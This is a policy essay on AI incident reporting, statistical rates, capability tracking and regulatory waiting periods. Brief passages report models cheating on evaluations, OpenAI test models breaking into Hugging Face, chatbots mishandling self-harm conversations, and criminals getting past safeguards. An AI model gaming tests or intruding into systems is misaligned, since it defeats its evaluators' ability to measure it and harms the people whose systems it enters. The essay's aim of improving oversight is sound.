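Lawyers and lobbyists disagree most about the downsides of disclosure. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Thierer warns that reports could lead to litigation and that a proposal that had this effect would be unlikely to become law. But he is open to some reporting, and suggests "a more focused approach on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities".

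Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance organisation that wants a national incident database, replies that reporting reduces the legal risk. When a company is sued, it often has to show that it took reasonable care. If it has reported its incidents, studied other companies' reports and fixed the problems it found, it has the documents to prove that it did.

Jeanmarie's argument is convincing for a company that acts on what it learns. For one that doesn't, the same file would prove that it knew about the danger and did nothing. Careless companies can respond to that risk by keeping fewer records, and Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that some firms do, though it may still be good policy for such companies to fear their own records. Individuals share the fear. In another survey Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if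 the reports were protected from use in court proceedings. This doesn't contradict the doctors who blamed a lack of time or knowledge, because they were answering a different question.

The simplest protection would be to give companies immunity from lawsuits over any incident they report. But this would undermine the case for waiting, which relies on lawsuits to deal with harm in the meantime. An injured customer would have neither a regulator nor a court to turn to.

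A better rule would protect only the report itself. The injured customer's lawyer could not use the pharmacy's report as evidence of fault, but could still obtain the chatbot's logs, question the engineers and sue. American law already treats National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in much the same way, and under FDA rules a device report is not in itself an admission that the device caused the harm. The protection should also be conditional. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour for companies that report promptly and openly and have not been wilfully negligent. A company that filed late, or left out the worst part as Cruise did, would lose the protection.

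Publication needs similar care, because plaintiffs' lawyers can read a public database as easily as researchers can. All 11 systems in Gailmard and colleagues' survey give the public some access, though several release only summaries or reports without names. For AI, the agency could publish the counts for each company and model version immediately and hold back the narrative until the company has fixed the fault. It should not withhold the counts at a company's request, since the FDA's stapler reports became hidden after the FDA let companies file them elsewhere.

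## Turning reports into rates

Even if every company files on time, the agency ends the year with only a count, and a count can rise for three reasons. The systems may do more harm each time somebody uses them, people may use them more, or a larger fraction of the harm may reach the record. An identity connects the three:

reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting share

The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of use, whether or not anyone reports them. The reporting share is the fraction of those incidents that someone reports.

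Suppose reports rise from 200 to 400 from one year to the next. Use triples, and the share of incidents that get reported rises from 5% to 8% because the agency has published a simpler form. There were 200 ÷ 0.05 = 4,000 incidents in the first year and 400 ÷ 0.08 = 5,000 in the second. Incidents rose by 25% while use tripled, so the rate per use fell to 1.25 ÷ 3, or about 42%, of its earlier level, even though reports doubled.

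This result depends heavily on the reporting share, which nobody observes directly. If the share had fallen from 5% to 2%, perhaps because people had grown used to the failures, the same 400 reports would represent 20,000 incidents, and with the same usage figures the rate per use would have risen by 67%.

A falling rate means the product is becoming safer to use, but the total matters too, because hospitals have to treat everyone who is hurt. In the first version, there were 1,000 more incidents than the year before.

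### Chatbots and self-harm

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to chatbots. They first put the question in a standard form: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a given group exposed to a given risk? In their main example, the group is conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them.

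The researchers found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but three of the 12 described safety tests and three more were general accounts, such as a warning from a psychologists' association. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general accounts, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the real numbers from other sources. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results on how often its models responded badly. Combining these with user numbers, the researchers estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024, with about 2.4 million bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, with about 4 million bad responses. Bad responses rose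 by a factor of 1.7 while conversations tripled, so the estimated rate of bad responses per conversation fell from 60% to about 33%.

These rough figures assume that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which may be badly wrong for the companion apps popular with teenagers. OpenAI had also tested its models on especially difficult conversations, so applying the results to all conversations probably overstates the harm. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm and 1.5 in the exposure, their simulation gave a 59% probability that use was rising while the rate fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. They could not classify the trend in the remaining 32% of cases. This only weakly supports the claim that chatbots are getting safer, but it is better evidence than the sixfold rise in database entries.

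### What the public databases count

Four public collections track AI incidents, and all of them depend mainly on news coverage.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event under one number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, after an editor noticed fabricated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. The search found events that foreign journalists had ignored, but it does not mean that Kosovo had a tenth of the world's AI incidents, and Atherton warns against interpreting such clusters as frequencies. Many of the new entries also concern events from earlier years.

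The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else, drawing on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. On December 5, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The latest hazards included an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction and a cryptocurrency company's new research fund. A fall in the price of bitcoin, which the monitor linked to fears about AI and encryption, appeared twice. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older records, so a comparison across that date may partly reflect that change.

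The AIAAIC Repository began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, and its editors select incidents and controversies by hand. It had 1,478 entries in the data used by *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). The fourth collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by cause and severity. In March 2026 it listed 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Adding its total to the AI Incident Database's counts the same events twice.

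*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the first three collections and removed hazards and duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, including 6,129 that came only from the OECD's monitor. This is probably the best current total of publicly known incidents, but it includes only those that reached the press.

Press coverage can raise or lower the share of incidents that get reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, points out that public excitement about AI brings more reports just as use is growing, which can make use look more dangerous than it is. Later, as failures become routine, journalists cover fewer of them. According to the study, this second effect is probably much larger. Some harms are rarely reported at any stage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026),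 which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependence on a chatbot or slow persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

Each type of harm needs its own measure of exposure, because dividing by the wrong quantity gives a misleading rate. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but a wave of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower that share without making anybody safer. The number of ChatGPT users is also a poor denominator. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million to 300 million between January 2024 and January 2025, so incidents per ChatGPT user probably fell. But many of those incidents were deepfake scams or robotaxi crashes, which have little to do with how many people use ChatGPT.

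### What statistical corrections can fix

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the news-based counts with methods epidemiologists use on incomplete disease data. They adjusted recent months' counts for reports still to come, divided counts by exposure where they could, and used Google search interest to allow for bursts of media attention. They then tried to assign each month to a phase, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", that might guide a government's response.

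California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the AI Incident Database with an official record. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database had at most four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20. The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

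The two records diverged most clearly after Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. At the same time, apparent risk rose in the news-based series because journalists were writing about Cruise.

Mileage figures were of limited help. The database had 39 incidents from a period when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The rate drifted downwards, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but even if the rate were constant, a trend at least as strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time. The rate also includes some incidents from outside California but only miles driven within the state.

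Deepfakes had no official record of exposure, so the researchers measured it with "stars", the bookmarks that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted stars for eight deepfake tools and gave older stars less weight. After the corrections, risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. This finding held under many changes to the model's settings, but every version used the same kind of denominator. In 2025 the raw count reached its highest level, 13.2 incidents a month, while the corrected figure returned to about its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had fallen. Stars may be a poor measure of exposure, because most people who make a deepfake with a phone app have never starred anything on GitHub.

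Corrections of this kind can fill in recent months, discount a burst of publicity and, if the exposure figures are sound, produce a rate. They cannot recover events that no journalist covered, and they work badly when the share of events reported changes for unknown reasons. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the reports and judge the phase themselves. They show that a knowledgeable reader could use the database to identify Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's expansion and exit, but they had already analysed the official record, so this was not a blind test of what a panel could do.

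#### Estimating the reporting share

An agency with two separate lists of the same harm can estimate the reporting share. If the pharmacy reports 60 poisonings, poison control centres record 40, and 24 cases appear on both lists, then the pharmacy reported 24 of the centres' 40 cases, or 60%. Its 60 reports suggest about 100 poisonings in all. The method assumes that appearing on one list makes a case no more likely to appear on the other. But severe cases tend to appear on both lists and mild cases on neither, so the true total is probably higher. An auditor who checks a random sample of the chatbot's conversations can find some of the cases missing from both lists.

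### Three records from 2026

Driverless taxis come closest to a complete calculation. Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to June 2026, with the record of comparable human drivers and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes, according to a November 2026 article in Fortune. The comparison has a well-defined harm, a known exposure and a human baseline. Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but the federal crash-reporting order gives outsiders a separate record of the crashes. A low average injury rate can still hide a new problem. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo says nobody was hurt. If so, the injury rate does not include the event.

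Japan's data breach reports showed a surge but not its cause. Companies there already had to report breaches, and in the first 16 days of October 2026 the privacy regulator received 830 reports involving unauthorised access, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily pace. The number of companies holding personal data cannot have grown that much in six months. Better reporting can't easily explain the increase either. Even if companies had reported only a quarter of breaches in the spring, perfect reporting in October would have raised the count fourfold at most. However, one break-in at a shared supplier might lead dozens of its customers to file reports, and the count alone can't rule that out. Nippon.com links many of the breaches to AI, but a victim usually knows only that somebody got in.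 Regulators relying on this record during a waiting period would have noticed the surge within weeks, then needed investigators to find out what caused it.

Counts of software vulnerabilities are harder to interpret. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded that year by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Many of these flaws had presumably been in the software for years, so the increase mainly reflects better searching. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

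Because the share stayed at 1.4% as the total grew, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from less than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI had merely uncovered obscure flaws that attackers ignore, the share would have fallen. Attackers may be using the new discoveries, or security firms may have become better at noticing attacks. To tell whether people are in more danger, an analyst would also need to know how many computers run the flawed software and how quickly their owners install the fixes.

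### What a quiet record can prove

The most serious harms are the rarest, so a waiting period may end without one. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per unit of exposure, the probability of seeing none in *n* units is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. An analyst who has seen no incidents can therefore be 95% confident, in the statistical sense, that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

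If five frontier developers go three years without a critical safety incident, they accumulate 15 incident-free developer-years. This method then gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 incidents per developer per year, or one incident a year across all five. The true rate could therefore still be as high as one a year, though three incident-free years would then have a probability of only 5%.

Underreporting weakens the result further. The bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × reporting share), so if only half of critical incidents are reported to the state, the same absence of reports is compatible with two such incidents a year.

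By the same rule, even if all 38 spaceflight operations with people aboard from 2018 to 2023 ended safely, the risk of disaster on each could have been as high as about 8%. Waymo's 270 million miles are plenty for comparing injury crashes, but not deaths. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles, so Waymo would need about 300 million miles without one to show with the same confidence that its cars do no worse.

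#### When ten reports become twenty

Small counts also make trends hard to see. Suppose an agency receives 10 reports in the first year and 20 in the second, with the same exposure and reporting share. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 30 reports would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 20, in either direction, is about 10%. This chance is called the two-sided p-value, and by convention statisticians usually call a change significant only if it is 5% or less. To meet that threshold, the second year would have needed at least 23 reports.

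Real reports are less independent than coin tosses. If each underlying fault produced two reports, the agency would have seen five faults and then ten, and the p-value would be about 0.30. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents cluster in this way because one famous case can draw attention to many others.

A p-value of 0.10 is weak evidence of a change, not evidence that nothing has changed. A legislator who dismisses a doubling as "not significant" reads too much into weak data, as does one who panics over it. If the possible harm is severe, the sensible response is to investigate the 20 reports individually.

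### How long a period must last

The rule for quiet records can be turned round to set the length of a waiting period. To rule out a harm rate *r*, the designers need 3/*r* units of exposure without an incident, so the shortest useful period is:

years = 3 ÷ (harm rate × exposure per year × reporting share)

The table applies this formula to four invented cases.

| Harm rate to rule out | Exposure per year | If every incident is reported | If one in five is reported |
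|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks | 4 months | 18 months |
| 1 in 1 million customers | 4 million customers | 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1 in 100 million miles | 150 million miles | 2 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 10 developer-years | 5 developers | 6 years | 30 years |

These are minimum times, because they assume that no incident occurs. A single incident raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* and lengthens the period by more than half. The last row shows that three years is too short to establish by counting that catastrophes are rare. For those risks, the government has to rely on near misses and tests of what the models can do.

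For more common harms, the question is instead whether the rate is above the baseline. In the pharmacy example, the leaflet led to two serious poisonings per million customers, so we would expect eight among four million customers. The chatbot's record shows 12, or three per million. If the chatbot were no worse than the leaflet, 12 or more would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's true rate runs from about 1.6 to 5.2 per million.

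The exposure needed to distinguish a suspected rate from a known baseline depends on the ratio between them, *k*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst needs enough exposure to expect about 1.96 ÷ (√*k* − 1)² incidents at the baseline rate. Distinguishing three incidents per million customers from two (*k* = 1.5) takes about 39 expected incidents, or 19 million customers. At four million customers a year, that is nearly five years. Distinguishing six per million from two (*k* = 3) takes about half a year. The twelve-month extension in the invented decision rule would therefore be too short to reliably distinguish three per million from two. The designers should either accept that uncertainty or include more pharmacies.

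If nobody has measured the baseline and the agency must estimate it from an equal amount of exposure, the required number of incidents doubles, which is a strong reason to collect baseline figures before the waiting period starts. Comparing states with and without rules also doubles the required number, because it divides the incidents between two groups.

A longer period helps only partly, because AI products change while the data accumulate. According to the estimates that Mengesha and colleagues used, ChatGPT's default model gave a bad response in about 60% of difficult self-harm conversations until July 2025, and in about 8% from October. An average over the whole year would describe neither version. Analysts can calculate a separate rate for each version, but each rate is then based on less exposure and has a wider margin of error. Some products will be replaced before anyone has enough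 data to judge them, and regulators will have to rely more on testing for those.

### The exposure figures companies would supply

Outsiders cannot calculate any of these rates without figures that mostly sit inside companies. For a waiting period on chatbots and agents, each company would have to supply, every month:

- the number of conversations, tasks or agent-hours, for each model version
- the number of separate users, with an estimate of how many are children
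- a breakdown by country or state, and by broad use, such as health, finance or software
- for agents, the number of actions taken without human approval and the kinds of tools they could reach
- the number of conversations in each category of special concern, such as self-harm, with the method used to detect them and its error rate
- the dates of any changes to the model, its standing instructions or the company's detection methods

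The dates in the last item would help an analyst tell better monitoring from a more dangerous product.

Businesses that build products on someone else's model would supply the figures for their own services. Developers that publish their models' weights could report the number of downloads, but this is a weak measure of use, since one download may serve one hobbyist or a million customers.

The full list would be excessive for a small firm, and a monthly total for each product would usually be enough. Large companies already count requests to bill for them, and OpenAI's 2025 disclosure shows that a company can measure even a sensitive category. Mengesha and colleagues report that Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, which is one reason their estimate had to treat all chatbots as if they were ChatGPT.

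Companies may also regard usage figures as trade secrets. The agency could receive the exact numbers in confidence and publish the rates with rounded totals, but outside researchers could not then check the arithmetic unless some of them had access to the exact numbers.

A company can also make its incident rate look better by inflating the denominator. If an agent sends itself 50 automatic messages to complete one task, counting messages instead of tasks makes the rate 50 times lower. The law should therefore define the unit of exposure as carefully as it defines an incident, and auditors should check both against the same logs.

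## Tracking what AI models can do during the wait

Suppose the first year of a three-year waiting period is quiet, and legislators cite that year when they decide what to do at the end. By then companies will have replaced most of the models that were in use that year, and the newer ones may have abilities that no model had in the first year.

Within months, new AI models can succeed at tasks that earlier ones always failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated computer network called Zero Energy, with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed to take over the network in every attempt. By December 1, two successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*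 (2026). Even a perfect record of the harm people did with GPT-5.6 Sol would not have revealed that its successors could do this.

Only *capability tracking*, a series of linked tests on the models themselves, could have done so.

### The main measures

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series, the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

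probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *b* is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% success rate. If *b* is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them, which is usually several times less than a human would need. It also leaves out a lot of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always completed about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, and never completed another third.

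METR's newest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about 196 days (six and a half months) over the whole record, which starts in 2019. A later fit for models since 2023 gave 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

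Horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model fails very few tasks, the data barely show at what task length its success rate would drop to half. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The steady trend could still be wrong if METR's strongest professionals worked on the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether they did.

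The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical method that can also put students who sat different exams on one scale. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead in software engineering, as Lee notes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A typical 90% interval is about three points either way, which equals nearly three months of progress at 14 points a year.

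AISI calculates a time horizon for cybersecurity alone, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The next two models it tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

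The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluates models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Separate comparisons like this become a series only if CAISI links its tests from one year to the next. The series must also be public for legislators to use it. Until its first trends report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

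### How quickly early data expire

A measure that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months.

| Doubling time | Growth over 36 months | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35-fold | 23 months |
| 4 months | 512-fold | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 1,024-fold | 12 months |

If the horizon starts at a 40-hour week, 35-fold growth would take it to about eight months of full-time work, and 1,024-fold growth to nearly twenty years. Nobody has a test that could confirm a twenty-year horizon, and AISI warns that a curve fitted to past results is not a prediction. Epoch AI's index implies more modest progress. At 14 points a year, it would rise 42 points in three years, about the difference in score between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra.

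Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a human two minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

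How often to test depends on how much change a government can safely miss. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. If an agency tests every three months and each test takes two weeks, its latest result can be three and a half months old, long enough for a measure that doubles every 3.6 months to nearly double. With yearly tests, the measure could grow elevenfold before the next result. Quarterly tests of one model from each of five developers would mean 20 evaluations a year, or about 40 weeks of work for one team.

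Testing more often than that would catch a sudden jump earlier but would do little to make the estimated trend more precise. METR (2026) reports that its horizon estimates are often off by a factor of two in either direction. With errors that large, two independent readings must differ by a factor of about 2.7 before the difference can be distinguished from measurement error, and horizons take about five months to grow that much. Readings taken on the same tasks share some of their errors, so the time needed is somewhat shorter.

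The designers also have to decide how much the models can change before old incidents stop being informative. There is no correct answer. If they choose, for example, a tenfold increase in the horizon, incidents stay informative for about two years at the slowest pace in the table and one year at the fastest.

This limit conflicts with the minimum lengths in the previous section. If the agency needs five years of data but the data are out of date after one, it can never gather enough by counting incidents. For example, if the pharmacy chatbot runs for a year with no reported serious poisonings, the agency can only rule out a rate above 0.75 per million customers, or 3.75 if it hears of one case in five.

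The waiting period can run longer than a year, as long as the final decision rests mainly on recent incidents and tests. Older records still help investigators recognise a type of harm. Data expires when the model changes rather than after a fixed time, so a pharmacy that used the same version for three years could use all three years of its data.

### How tracking fails

#### Tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. One newer test, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), grades whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. In November the best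 score in Anthropic's comparison was 49.1%, so the test can still measure improvement.

AISI's cyber suite is close to the limit of what it can measure. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. METR labeled readings above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used until the November update. The newer, longer tasks have a different weakness, because METR mostly estimates how long a human would take instead of timing people.

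The remedy is to build the next test before the current one stops being useful, and to run both on the same models. Without that overlap, a change in the tasks can be mistaken for a change in the technology. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. An agency can rerun an old model on a new test only if it still has access to the model. Published weights provide that access, and for closed models the law could require developers to keep retired versions available to the agency.

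Models can also cheat on tests, so someone has to read the transcripts before a score is recorded. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

#### Scores depend on effort and tools

AISI limits each attempt in its main cyber series to 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated attacks and expects that performance would improve further with more. The low limit keeps results comparable between years, but those results understate what a well-funded attacker could do, and recent models gain the most from a higher limit.

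The agency should test every model twice during the waiting period, once under fixed conditions to track the trend, and once with the best tools and the largest budget it can afford to find out what the model can do. It should run the second test with the safeguards off, as AISI did with Zero Energy, because criminals sometimes get past safeguards.

#### The strongest models are unreleased

A public series covers publicly released models, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Globaia, METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's published one mainly because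 it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Unreleased models matter to the public because they can cause harm, as when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. A model can also become more capable while keeping the same name. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that, in three of ten attempts, completed a simulated attack no model had finished before.

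Testing should therefore happen at fixed intervals instead of when models are released. Regulators could require each frontier developer to submit its strongest model every quarter, whether or not it plans to sell it. California already requires developers to summarize the risks of using their models internally, but the summaries do not have to include comparable scores. A score and a date give a rival little help in building the model, although companies will object that results reveal trade secrets.

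#### A test score is not a harm

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. METR's update also covered tasks that need judgement, such as designing an evaluation METR could use. No model designed one that was good enough, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the standard.

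In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work, using data OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the horizons he derived from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

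If he is right, incident data about office work stay useful longer than the table suggests. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where a break-in is easy to check because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on easy-to-check tasks, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

Experiments can measure a model's effect on people more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make training software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but an agency could use the same design to measure, for example, how much a model helps an amateur find security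 flaws.

The waiting period should also compare test results with events outside the laboratory, because a jump in a test score followed by a jump in a related real-world count is stronger evidence than either alone. One such count, disclosures of software vulnerabilities, rose sharply after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### The open-weight lag as a clock

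Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the model, block a user or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. The delay between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones therefore gives a government a rough idea of how long it has before a capability spreads beyond anyone's ability to monitor it.

An analyst calculates the lag by looking up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, scored 152 on Epoch's index in June 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so the lag was seven months.

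How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill and on the open model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Earlier in the year, AISI had estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The agency should measure the lag separately for each dangerous skill, because if it had relied on the overall figure, it would have expected about half as much time to prepare for cyberattacks as it had.

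If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, people will be able to download a model that can take over a network like Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. AISI tested the Astra models without their cyber safeguards, so its result also suggests what an open copy might do. In a 36-month waiting period, any cyber capability that a closed model shows in the first 29 months will probably be available in an open model before the period ends.

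After the clock runs out, incident reports become harder to interpret, because a smaller share of incidents gets reported just as more people gain access to the capability. The number of reports could drop while the harm grows, so the agency should then rely more on reports from victims, hospitals and security firms.

The lag between closed and open models also sets a deadline for the government. If the lag is six months and a rule on releasing weights takes a year to write, the weights will be out before the rule is finished. Helping hospitals and water companies repair their systems would still be useful then, and that work can start the day a closed model passes the test.

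### Ending the period early

A capability trigger is a decision rule based on a test result instead of a count of harm. For example, the drafted security rules for frontier developers might take effect within 30 days if any frontier model, released or not, takes over the agency's hardest test network in at least five of ten attempts, without human help and with the model's safeguards turned off. The waiting period could continue for everyone else, because a hacking test result doesn't justify regulating unrelated products such as a pharmacy's chatbot.

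With only ten attempts, luck can affect the result. A model with a true success rate of 30% would pass this test about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 70% would pass about 95% of the time. Requiring a pass in two separate sets of ten reduces those chances to about 2% and 91%. In AISI's tests on an easier simulated network, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Only Mythos Preview would have passed the first set, but with so few attempts, the gap is too small to conclude with confidence that the models' true success rates differ.

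The threshold also has to allow for delay. If the measured capability doubles every *D* months and rules take *L* months to take effect, the capability will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before they do, so the threshold should be the level considered dangerous divided by that factor. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a six-month delay, a threshold based on the time horizon should be set at about a third of the dangerous level. If the rules are already drafted and the delay is one month, it can be about four fifths. If the agency needed the five years that the FAA expected to spend on its spaceflight rules, no useful threshold would be low enough.

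Any such threshold is arbitrary, since nothing about a model changes when it succeeds a fifth time instead of a fourth, but a slightly wrong threshold does limited harm. At the present pace, a time-horizon threshold that is off by a factor of two brings the rules in three or four months too early or too late. By contrast, the spaceflight indicators had no thresholds, which left the decision open for years.

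A more serious version of the objection is that the test may measure the wrong thing, as Naam's figures suggest many tests do. Designers can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by choosing a test that closely resembles the feared harm and by making the triggered rules temporary unless later evidence supports them. But for a harm as rare as a catastrophe, the alternative is to wait until people have been hurt.

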